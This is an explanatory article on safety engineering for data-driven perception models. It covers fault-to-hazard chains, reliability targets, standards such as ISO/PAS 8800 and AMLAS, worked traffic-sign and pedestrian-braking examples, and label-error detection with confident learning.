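# Training and evaluation principles for avoiding safety-related faults in data-driven models

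## What is a safety-related fault in a data-driven model?

A data-driven model is a computer model whose input-output behaviour comes from data instead of rules a programmer wrote. To build one that recognises stop signs, developers collect photographs, label each one as showing a stop sign or not, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. For images, the model is usually a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers.

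Makers of cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices want to use data-driven models because they can do things that nobody knows how to program. But the models also make mistakes, which in these fields can injure people. Engineers, standards bodies and regulators have therefore developed principles for training and evaluation, such as controlling the data, preparing for rare cases and testing the model on new examples. These principles target safety-related faults, a narrower category than errors in general, and specifying that category requires a few definitions.

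### From a fault to a hazard

A fault is a defect in the data, the training or the resulting model that can cause a wrong output. Suppose that none of the photographs used to train a car's stop-sign detector shows a stop sign under snow. That gap is a fault, but it has no effect until the camera records a snow-covered sign and the model wrongly outputs "no stop sign". If nothing else in the car corrects the error, the car drives through the intersection and may injure someone, depending on the cross traffic. This is a hazard, which ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines as "a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour".

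*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2023) describes the same chain and calls the circumstance that starts it (here, the snow) a triggering condition. The chain can also break after a wrong output, as in one of the paper's examples. A car meets a newly designed road sign that orders drivers to stop, and the model, which was trained on nothing like it, mistakes it for another sign. If the other sign also orders drivers to stop, the car still stops.

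Which wrong outputs matter, then? Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work this out for a stop-sign recogniser. The job of their system is to make the car stop wherever there is a stop sign. A false alarm does not defeat that purpose. A false "no stop sign" does, unless the component also marks the output as doubtful, because the car can then slow down or ask the driver to take over. What remains is a false "no stop sign" without a warning, and this is the safety-related failure. (Strictly, Kläs and colleagues use the term for every false "no stop sign" and treat the missing warning as a further condition. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, builds the condition into the definition: the processing behind the model does not compensate for the error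 well enough, so that an unsafe action can follow.)

Which faults are safety-related depends on the model's function. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) point out that even a protective shutdown can be dangerous in the wrong situation. A needless emergency stop in front of a truck is a likely example. Ordinary training ignores differences in how dangerous errors are. Abrecht and colleagues note that a standard loss function gives no extra weight to mistaking a person for road, although that is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck.

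Harm can also arise without any wrong output. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found the standard's definition of a hazard too narrow and wanted it to include such cases. For example, a driver who comes to trust an automated steering function may stop watching the road. Better training data would not help much to prevent this.

### What an error rate measures

Developers normally divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, choose between versions of it using the validation set, and judge the final version once on the test set. The division is necessary because a model can learn incidental details of its training photographs, score very well on them and do badly on new ones.

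The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. On a test set one simply counts. For a model in use, Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs x, which in slightly simpler notation is

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · p(x)

where w(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and p(x) is the probability that x occurs. The formula clears up something that can look odd. A model that no longer learns gives the same output every time for the same image, so it has no randomness of its own; the chance comes from the road, which decides what images the camera takes. It follows that one and the same model has different error rates in different places, and that a test set gives a good estimate only if its images resemble, in kind and in proportion, those that the model will get.

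For that reason developers have to state an application scope, the conditions under which they intend the model to work. Standards call it the operational design domain. Kläs and colleagues give the example of "public streets in Germany", a scope that a car leaves when it crosses into France or when Germany introduces a new stop sign. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) mentions a much narrower scope for a model that inspects welds, where experts limited image rotation to 30 degrees either way and displacement of the workpiece to 5 millimetres. A factory can enforce limits like these, which is not possible on a street.

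Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. Using the model outside its scope causes a shift, but so do many changes within the scope. Abrecht and colleagues list the change of seasons, ageing sensors, new fashions in clothing, and a camera or image processing different from that used for the training data.

### Where the faults come from

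Abrecht and colleagues collect fourteen "safety concerns" and sort them into four groups. They wrote specifically about networks that perceive an automated car's surroundings, but the groups are general enough to be useful elsewhere.

The first group in their scheme is the open-world context. A street offers practically endless variety and a data set is finite, so some kinds of object appear so rarely in the data that the model recognises them less reliably than common ones. The second group is data preparation, which includes leakage. For example, nearly identical frames from one video may end up in both the training set and the test set, which makes the measured error rate too low. The third group is properties of the network itself, such as brittleness. In an experiment that the paper cites, pasting a guitar onto a picture of a monkey made a network detect a person. The last group is analysis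 and evaluation. An average score usually counts a distant object as heavily as a near one, so a model can score well and still miss the objects that matter most for driving safely.

The scheme is a little loose under a strict definition of a fault. The open world is not defective, and a poor evaluation misses defects in a model rather than adding them. Starting from sources is still useful in practice, because the same failure can have different causes that need different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because an attacker designed a sticker to fool it or because the training set lacked that sign design. A team that looks only at the missed sign does not know which remedy to pick.

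### Why functional-safety standards do not cover these faults

Many standards for safety-related electronics are based on IEC 61508, whose first edition appeared between 1998 and 2000. It covers safety functions, such as a light barrier that shuts down a machine when someone reaches in. Engineers assess the risk and assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that on the Copenhagen Metro, door control has SIL 3 and the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, has SIL 4.

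The level determines which development measures the software needs, by way of tables in the standard. It also sets a probability target for the safety function as a whole:

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: failures per demand | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
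| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Adler and Klaes explain that, in practice, engineers apply these targets only to random hardware faults, such as a relay that wears out. A software fault is systematic, meaning that the same input in the same state always produces the same failure. So the standard gives no failure probability for software and relies on careful development instead. Pai describes the same distinction between hardware and software in civil aviation.

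A data-driven model is software too, and its faults are systematic, but the tables of measures are meant for programs that people write. Salay and colleagues went through the 75 software techniques in ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and examined the 34 that concern individual software units. Some apply directly, such as testing with boundary values. A walk-through, in which reviewers go over the code together, would need adapting, because nobody can read a neural network that way. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a neural network.

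A deeper mismatch is that ISO 26262 assumes a full specification of what each component should do, so that engineers can check every later step against it. A data-driven model has a training set in place of that specification, and the training set is always incomplete. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian. Khlaaf (2023) notes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Burton adds that conventional methods remain useful for the hardware and software on which the model runs. They can catch a division by zero there, but they will not detect that the training set lacks photographs of snow.

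Adler and Klaes considered whether new tables of measures could be written for learned models, but saw an obstacle in the old tables. The new measures should be as effective as the traditional ones at the same level, but the standards never state how effective those are. Adler and Klaes prefer an assurance case, which is a documented argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

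Standards bodies have since started to address this gap. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 now covers hardware and systematic faults in cars, ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short although nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance but concludes that the existing standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. Outside the car industry, a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), serves as interim guidance. A more detailed specification, TS 22440, is unfinished; the comment period for a committee draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed only on April 11, 2026.

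### How large is the gap?

Data-driven models may miss reliability targets even when developers take the right measures. In 2022, Adler and Klaes compared the SIL 4 target of 1 failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands with the error rates of data-driven models for common classification tasks. By their estimate, the models generally erred in 1 of 10 to 1 of 1,000 cases, even after developers had applied many of the usual measures. That makes the models too unreliable by a factor of 10 to 10,000, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares. The range for the models is a rule of thumb from two experienced engineers, who cite no measurements for it.

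Newer comparisons give similar results. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) compares the SIL targets with the best results on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Those models still misclassified about 1 image in 100, even when an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five best guesses. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who include engineers at the train maker Alstom, wrote in September 2026 that the accuracy target for AI models is typically 80 to 99%, which is below what the SILs require, and that railways do not currently use AI in safety-critical functions.

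All three comparisons are between different quantities. The rail targets are per hour, while accuracy is per input. This difference counts against the model, since one that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. However, accuracy counts every error, including harmless ones, and SIL 4 is the strictest level. A SIL 1 function that is needed at most once a year may fail on up to 1 in 10 demands, and many classifiers already meet that limit.

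The more important objection is that the target applies to the whole function, not to the error rate of one component. Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign, and that may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The model gets twelve images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six. If the model misses the sign in 1 image out of 10, the chance of seven or more misses among twelve independent images is only about 5 in 100,000, so a mediocre model would meet the target with some margin.

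Much of the example's result depends on two features. The target is lenient because the pilots are also looking out for the sign and the system is a second line of defence. The calculation also requires the twelve images to be independent, but snow on a sign appears in all twelve. In the extreme case, where the model gets either every image of a sign right or every image wrong, the system misses 1 sign in 10 and the repetition doesn't help. The gap of 2022 is therefore real for a model that works alone. How far a good system design narrows it depends largely on whether the model's errors occur singly or in clusters.

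### What training and evaluation can do about a fault

Safety engineers distinguish four responses to faults, and *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) gives the standard definitions. Fault avoidance keeps faults from getting into the system. Fault removal involves finding, diagnosing and correcting them. Fault tolerance means building the system so that it does its job despite them. Fault forecasting means estimating how many faults remain, how often they will take effect and with what consequences.

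Training mostly serves fault avoidance, as when developers add photographs of snow-covered signs before training the model. Evaluation serves removal when a test shows that the model misses such signs and the developers repair it, and it serves forecasting when a test yields an estimate of how often the finished model will fail. Tolerance depends mainly on the rest of the system. Salay and colleagues suggest a redundant recogniser with a different model and different training data, so that a disagreement between the two exposes a possible failure. Training and evaluation also contribute to tolerance, since a warning about a doubtful output is only useful if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

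Standards for conventional software rely on avoiding and removing faults. Kläs and colleagues think this is not enough for data-driven models, because many faults are likely to remain after all reasonable effort, and avoiding or removing faults provides no evidence about those that remain. They therefore want the safety argument to include a quantitative forecast of the remaining faults. The forecast has to come from data that was not used to fix the model, because once developers have fixed the model against a set of test photographs, its error rate on those photographs no longer predicts its error rate on the road.

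## Which principles do standards and regulators propose?

Since about 2020, standards bodies, regulators and universities have written a good deal of guidance on training and evaluating data-driven models for safety-related uses. Their recommendations are much the same across industries. Few of the documents are binding so far, and some are still drafts.

### The main documents and their status

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It has no legal force, but later documents drew on it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes its six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, preparing the data, training, verification on separate data, and integration into the whole system. A team using AMLAS produces 34 artefacts,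 such as requirements, data sets and test results, which together make up the assurance case.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in series-production road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. Its clause titled "Principles for data-driven AI model training and evaluation" takes up less than a page, and most of the relevant requirements are in the chapters on safety requirements, data and verification. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, gives a worked example of how a team might meet these requirements.

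The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions in any industry. It sorts AI uses by their role in the system and by how far existing standards can apply to the technology. ISO/IEC notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. TR 5469 only provides information, but its unfinished successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements for engineers to use with the existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN.

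In aviation, the European agency EASA published general objectives before it approved any application, an approach that Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call "standards first" in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The American FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Both agencies take part in the work on a common industry standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States). The committee's August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, reported about 1,800 comments on a first ballot and a target date of June 2026. That date seems to have slipped, since the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026.

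In 2021, medical-device regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom issued ten non-binding guiding principles called Good Machine Learning Practice. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mainly sets out the research that is still missing.

The EU AI Act is legally binding. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no figure. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The two articles do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Act requires the EU to take them into account in the rules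 for those industries. EASA has started a rulemaking project for this purpose.

### Seven common principles

The table names the main proponents of each principle. "ISO" stands for ISO/PAS 8800.

| Principle | Fault it is meant to prevent | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| State the application scope | Developers train or test for the wrong conditions, or nobody notices that the model has left its intended conditions | AMLAS, ISO, FAA, National Academies |
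| Derive data requirements from safety requirements | The data set is large but lacks the cases on which safety depends | AMLAS, ISO, National Academies |
| Use relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Gaps, label faults, and classes too rare for the model to learn | AMLAS, Hawkins, EASA; in part the EU AI Act and the medical-device regulators |
| Test on independent data that separate people collected | Leakage, and blind spots common to the training and test sets | National Academies, Hawkins; AMLAS and the medical-device regulators for the independence of the data |
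| Show robustness over stated ranges | The model fails in rain, glare or other conditions within its scope | Hawkins, EASA, FAA; the EU AI Act without ranges |
| Record design choices | Nobody can trace a fault to its origin, or the installed model differs from the tested one | AMLAS, Hawkins, EASA |
| Monitor the model after release | Distribution shift and new kinds of object | ISO, EASA, National Academies, medical-device regulators, EU AI Act |

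Requiring separate people goes further than the usual division into training, validation and test sets. A team that forgot about snow when it collected training data will probably forget about it again when it collects test data. The National Academies would apply the same idea to requirements. If several teams write them independently and largely agree, that suggests the requirements are sound.

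The documents give different advice on updating a model after release. The National Academies want developers to keep collecting examples of new kinds of object from the field and retraining the model on them for as long as it is in use. But ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier tests, because the model no longer behaves as it did when engineers checked it. Both aviation authorities therefore start with models that stay fixed after release. Developers can satisfy both positions if they retrain offline and repeat the tests before releasing each new version. ISO/PAS 8800 covers this in a clause on retraining, revalidation and renewed approval.

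### A worked example: traffic signs

Hawkins's example is a component that finds traffic signs in the camera images of a self-driving car in the United Kingdom. The work starts with the vehicle. Safety engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many images it gets of each, and how much distance it needs to stop. From this they derive three safety requirements for the component:

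- It must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not report one, "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins does not give the acceptable number of misses, so readers cannot check how the 95% follows from it. The figure also does not distinguish isolated misses from clusters, so a model that misses one sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appears would still pass. The second requirement is ambiguous, but it probably means that at most 1% of frames without a sign may produce a false detection. At ten frames a second, that would still allow one false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the rest of the system has to discard isolated detections.

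The team then translates the three requirements into terms developers can use to train and test a model. The mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 for object detectors, must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obscuration and sign damage.

Five data requirements follow. The team has about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, and sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing.

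| Data requirement | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | Accepted a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs occur on UK roads | Removed images of signs that do not apply there |
| The box that marks a sign contains all of it, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labelling staff and checked random samples |
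| Equal numbers of images for every sign in the British regulations | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
| Images for every viable combination of the stated conditions | Added synthetic fog, glare and rain where real images were too few |

Some of these solutions satisfy the wording of the requirements more than their purpose. The fourth requirement calls for every sign in the British regulations, but removing German signs does not add the missing British ones. Merging the wildlife warnings makes the classes equal in size, but the model can then no longer tell those warnings apart, which may not matter if the car only has to slow down. Taken literally, the fifth requirement covers 1,728 combinations of the listed conditions, including some that cannot occur.

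The developers then train many candidate models. They start from a network that already worked in an autonomous truck, which saves computing time, and log their choices and reasons. They pick a candidate that reaches 0.90 on the internal test data and has a good trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

For verification, people who took no part in the development build another data set. They include extra images at the extremes of the stated ranges, and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the score on this set does not estimate the error rate on the road, where such conditions are much rarer. To estimate that rate, the team would have to measure the error rate in each condition separately and weight the results by how often the condition occurs.

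In the last test, Hawkins wants the model to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Using a method that combines tests and formal verification, the team adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images. The chosen model keeps a score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, which is a setting of the image-processing method. The example does not give the equivalent visibility in metres or human drivers' performance at that level, so it does not show whether the model meets the human standard. If verification reveals a weakness, Hawkins notes that the developers could go back to the vehicle's safety engineers and agree that the car drives only up to a certain level of fog.

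### Can one score replace three safety requirements?

Hawkins describes mean average precision as a composite of how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well it locates the signs. He gives no formula, but the usual calculation is as follows.

The model draws a box around each object that it detects and attaches a confidence value. To judge a box, one divides the area that it shares with the true box by the total area that the two cover together. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). It is 1 for a perfect match, and a box often counts as correct from 0.5 upwards. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real signs that it finds. If the developers accept only boxes with high confidence, precision is usually high and recall low. As they lower the limit, recall rises and precision tends to fall.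 The average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The *mean* average precision is the mean of this value over all classes of object, and some versions also average over several IoU limits. For stop signs alone there is only one class.

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee 95% detection. Suppose a model finds 90% of the stop signs with no false detections, and never finds the other 10% however low the developers set the confidence limit. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 after that, so its average precision is 0.90. The model passes, but it cannot detect more than 90% of the signs. The score also summarises performance across all confidence limits, whereas the car will use only one.

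False detections are a problem too, because precision depends on the share of images that contain a sign. A model might detect 95% of stop signs and report a false one in 1% of the frames without a sign. If half the test images contain a stop sign, its precision is 99%. If one frame in 1,000 does, which is closer to real driving, its precision is about 9%. A good score on a data set full of signs is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will brake for a sign that isn't there.

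The score fits the requirement on position worst, because IoU compares areas in the image while the requirement is in metres. Suppose the car judges the distance of a sign by its apparent size, and the model draws a box that is centred on the sign but 29% too small in both width and height. The IoU is 0.5, so the box counts as correct under the usual limit, but the car would estimate that a sign 80 metres away is 113 metres away. To stay within 1.2 metres at that distance, the IoU would have to be about 0.97. A real car can improve its estimate with further images, a map or radar, so the requirement may still be achievable, but the score alone does not show that it is met.

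Hawkins recognises that the IoU threshold must be justified against all three safety requirements. For position, he asks the team to show that any IoU too low to count as acceptable in the score is also too low to meet the distance limit. As worded, this check runs in the wrong direction, since safety depends on every *acceptable* IoU meeting the distance limit. Mean average precision is convenient for comparing candidate models, but it cannot replace the three safety requirements, which the team can also measure on the chosen model.

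### SMIRK: a published safety case

Borg and colleagues set separate limits from the start. Their simulator-only system, SMIRK, brakes automatically when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Further checks reject images that differ too much from the training data or that contradict simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. If the network finds a pedestrian and the image passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

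The team published the software, the data and the complete assurance case, and believed this to be the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. The system resembles the traffic-sign detector closely enough for a comparison:

| | Traffic signs (Hawkins) | Pedestrians (Borg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | UK roads, with stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness | Rural single-lane road, clear day, up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one upright pedestrian |
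| Detection | 95% of frames within 80 m | 93% accuracy within 80 m; at most 7% missed within 50 m |
| Successive frames | No limit | In 99% of five-frame sequences, at most one miss |
| False detections | Probably at most 1% of frames | At most 0.1% per image |
| Position | Within 1.2 m | Within 50 cm |
| Data | About 52,000 photographs plus synthetic changes | Simulated images from 5,028 scenarios |
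| Verification | Data from people outside the development team | Engineers from a different company; human figures that the model had not seen |

The limit on false detections reflects a risk assessment in which either a missed pedestrian or a false detection could kill someone. The driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract the system when it brakes unnecessarily.

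The limit on successive frames is meant to catch clusters of misses. If the model missed 7% of frames independently of one another, about 4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses, four times as many as this limit allows. If the misses came in long runs, the share would be closer to 7%. To comply, the model has to miss far fewer frames than the 7% limit alone would allow.

The origin of the performance limits is less convincing. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guide, and the team confirmed in its own tests that it was workable for SMIRK. The team adapted the other limits from earlier research. This may be acceptable for a demonstration, but a manufacturer would have to derive such limits from the risk it considers tolerable, as Hawkins does in outline.

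The principles of complete training data and independent test data can conflict. Borg and colleagues could not satisfy both because their simulator offers only eight human figures. They used three for training and validation, two for internal tests and three for verification, so that the final test would use figures new to the model. This makes the test demanding, but the only child is among the verification figures, so the model had to learn to recognise pedestrians from adults alone.

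The independence also has limits. One company developed the model and another led the verification, but all images came from the same simulator. If the simulator draws pedestrians unrealistically, the training and verification data share that fault, and comparing them will not expose it. According to the paper, this problem is clearest for the objects that should not trigger braking, which in SMIRK are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

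Testing exposed two weaknesses. The check for unfamiliar images was highly unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. The IoU criterion also counted some results as errors when they made no practical difference. In one image, the model found the pedestrian but drew a much smaller box than the true one, which was probably so large because of a single pixel below the visible arm. The IoU was 0.3, so this counted as a false detection, although braking would have been right. The team concluded that developers need training to interpret such results and that tests of the whole system are essential. It planned 38 simulated driving scenarios for these system tests and repeated each with random changes of up to 10% to its numerical values.

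Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient for the model within its narrow scope, but state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their work shows that a team can carry out AMLAS in full, and that even a minimal scope leads to a large assurance case. It cannot show that AMLAS made the model safer, because nobody built a version of SMIRK without AMLAS for comparison.

### Activities without measured effects

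This last limitation applies to all the documents. They tell developers to derive data requirements, separate the teams and keep a log, but they do not quantify how much any of these activities reduces failures. Two teams can follow the same guidance and produce models of very different quality, and an assessor cannot tell from complete paperwork how often a model will miss a stop sign.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has raised a similar concern that the draft of ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model and to show that the installed system meets them. These characteristics include expected error, statistical confidence in the results, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour outside the intended scope. EASA's objectives combine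 both approaches. They include data management and traceability, as well as measuring performance on independent data and setting numerical bounds on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs.

The standards writers set objectives instead of fixed measures. ISO states in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk are "not possible" because the applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. ISO therefore offers principles that each project can use to build its own safety argument. A fixed table of techniques might also be out of date before a committee could agree on it; the joint committee behind ED-324 has existed since 2019 and has not yet published the standard.

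These reasons explain why the documents contain no figures, but the evidence is still missing. Adler and Klaes pointed out that the tables in the older standards lack it too. Conventional software has a long operating record that partly makes up for this, but data-driven models in safety functions have no such record. The National Academies conclude that current models do not meet safety-critical standards, because their training discounts rare events and nobody can guarantee their performance in all operating conditions.

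The aviation committee has responded by limiting the possible harm. Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. SAE International and EUROCAE restrict the first issue of ED-324 to functions at level C and below, and to models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before release. EASA also will not accept data-driven models at levels A and B for now. The FAA's first agreed case is a small level D neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

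## Does checking the data prevent faults?

A data set can contain wrong labels, lack whole conditions such as snow, or include too few examples of the cases that matter. Each of these faults needs its own check, because a perfectly labelled data set may still have no snow in it. Checks find many faults, especially wrong labels. It is unknown how much they reduce safety-related failures, because the main experiments did not measure those failures. They usually measured the share of all outputs that were correct.

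### Labelling the same images twice

The simplest check on labels is to have two people label the same images independently and compare their answers. The share of images on which they agree can be misleading when the object is rare. Suppose two labellers each mark 20 of 1,000 images as showing a stop sign, but only 10 images are marked by both. They agree on 980 images, or 98%, yet each left out half of the images that the other marked.

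A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement, 0.98, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random in the same proportions, 0.02² + 0.98² ≈ 0.961. Kappa is then about 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many signs both people missed. If all their marks are correct, the second labeller found 10 of the first one's 20 signs, which suggests that each finds about half of all signs. There would then be about 40 signs, 10 more than the 30 they found together. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same difficult signs. If the instructions tell both of them to ignore snow-covered signs, both will leave those signs out, and comparing their marks won't reveal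 the error.

A second person who labels the same data should not see the first person's answer. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) compared labels people gave with and without a suggested class. People tended to confirm the suggestion for some kinds of object, such as kitchen items, but the effect was weak or absent for the street scenes in KITTI, a public driving data set.

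Careful labelling takes a lot of work. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), the final decision on whether a box contained a pedestrian took an average of 48 answers, or about two minutes of labelling time, per box. Developers therefore look for software that can pick out suspicious labels, so that people only need to review those.

### Confident learning

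The best-known method is confident learning, which was designed for data with one label per item (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019, *Confident Learning*).

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and let it predict the labels of the fourth, then rotate until every image has a prediction. The model never judges an image that it trained on, since it might have memorised the wrong label.
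2. For each class, calculate a threshold, which is the average probability that the model assigns to the class over all images with that recorded label.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. The most probable of these is the suspected true label. If no class reaches its threshold, the image stays undecided.
4. Count the images in a table of recorded against suspected labels. Every image whose two labels differ is a candidate for review.

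Here is an invented example with ten images:

| Image | Recorded label | Probability of "stop sign" | Probability of "no stop sign" | Suspected true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop sign | 0.70 | 0.30 | stop sign |
| B | stop sign | 0.50 | 0.50 | stop sign |
| C | stop sign | 0.40 | 0.60 | undecided |
| D | stop sign | 0.10 | 0.90 | no stop sign |
| E | no stop sign | 0.45 | 0.55 | stop sign |
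| F, G | no stop sign | 0.10 | 0.90 | no stop sign |
| H, I, J | no stop sign | 0.05 | 0.95 | no stop sign |

The threshold for "stop sign" is the average of 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, which is 0.425. For "no stop sign" it is about 0.867. Image E shows why each class needs its own threshold. The model gives it a probability of 0.55 for "no stop sign" and 0.45 for "stop sign", so comparing the image's label with the more probable class would not flag it. But this model rarely gives "stop sign" a high probability, so 0.45 is relatively high, while 0.55 is unusually low for an image without a sign.

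The table of counts looks like this:

| | Suspected: stop sign | Suspected: no stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: stop sign | 2 | 1 |
| Recorded: no stop sign | 1 | 5 |

Because image C is undecided, the first row contains only three of the four images with that label, so the method scales the row up by 4/3. The estimated number of label faults is then 1.33 + 1 = 2.33, or 23% of the data.

A reviewer then looks at D and E. Image E might be a snow-covered sign that the labeller overlooked. Image D might be a correctly labelled sign that is hard for the model to recognise because it is behind a branch. A team that deleted both images without checking them would lose the kind of example most useful for training the model.

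Northcutt and colleagues tested the method by changing 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The default version found 84 to 91% of the wrong labels, and 67 to 78% of the images it flagged were mislabeled. At 40% wrong labels, a network trained only on the images left after cleaning classified about 87% of the test images correctly, compared with about 60% without cleaning. The gain was small on ImageNet's real labels.

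Confident learning can miss wrong labels that matter for safety because it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class but not on the particular image. Labellers who overlook stop signs mainly in snow violate this assumption. If they overlook most of the snowy signs, the model learns from the remaining data to classify such signs as "no stop sign", so its predictions match the wrong labels and none are flagged. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the faults that confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 do not match those that people recognise.

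### Label faults in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label faults in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item (or a sample, for the two largest datasets). An item counted as a fault if fewer than three workers agreed with its recorded label. About half of the flagged items were faults. The average fault rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%, and individual rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for amateur drawings.

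The label error rate for ImageNet was about 6%, but this counted only errors in images that the software had flagged. When experts checked a sample of the other images, they disputed 16% of the labels, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. Most of the disputed images showed two objects, but the label named only one. This is a fault in the labelling scheme, and it may be harmless for some uses.

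When Northcutt and colleagues corrected label faults, the ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed largely the same. A reversal appeared only when they compared the models on the wrongly labelled images alone. On those images, NASNet fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on a whole test set if the share of correctable label faults rose from about 3% to 9%.

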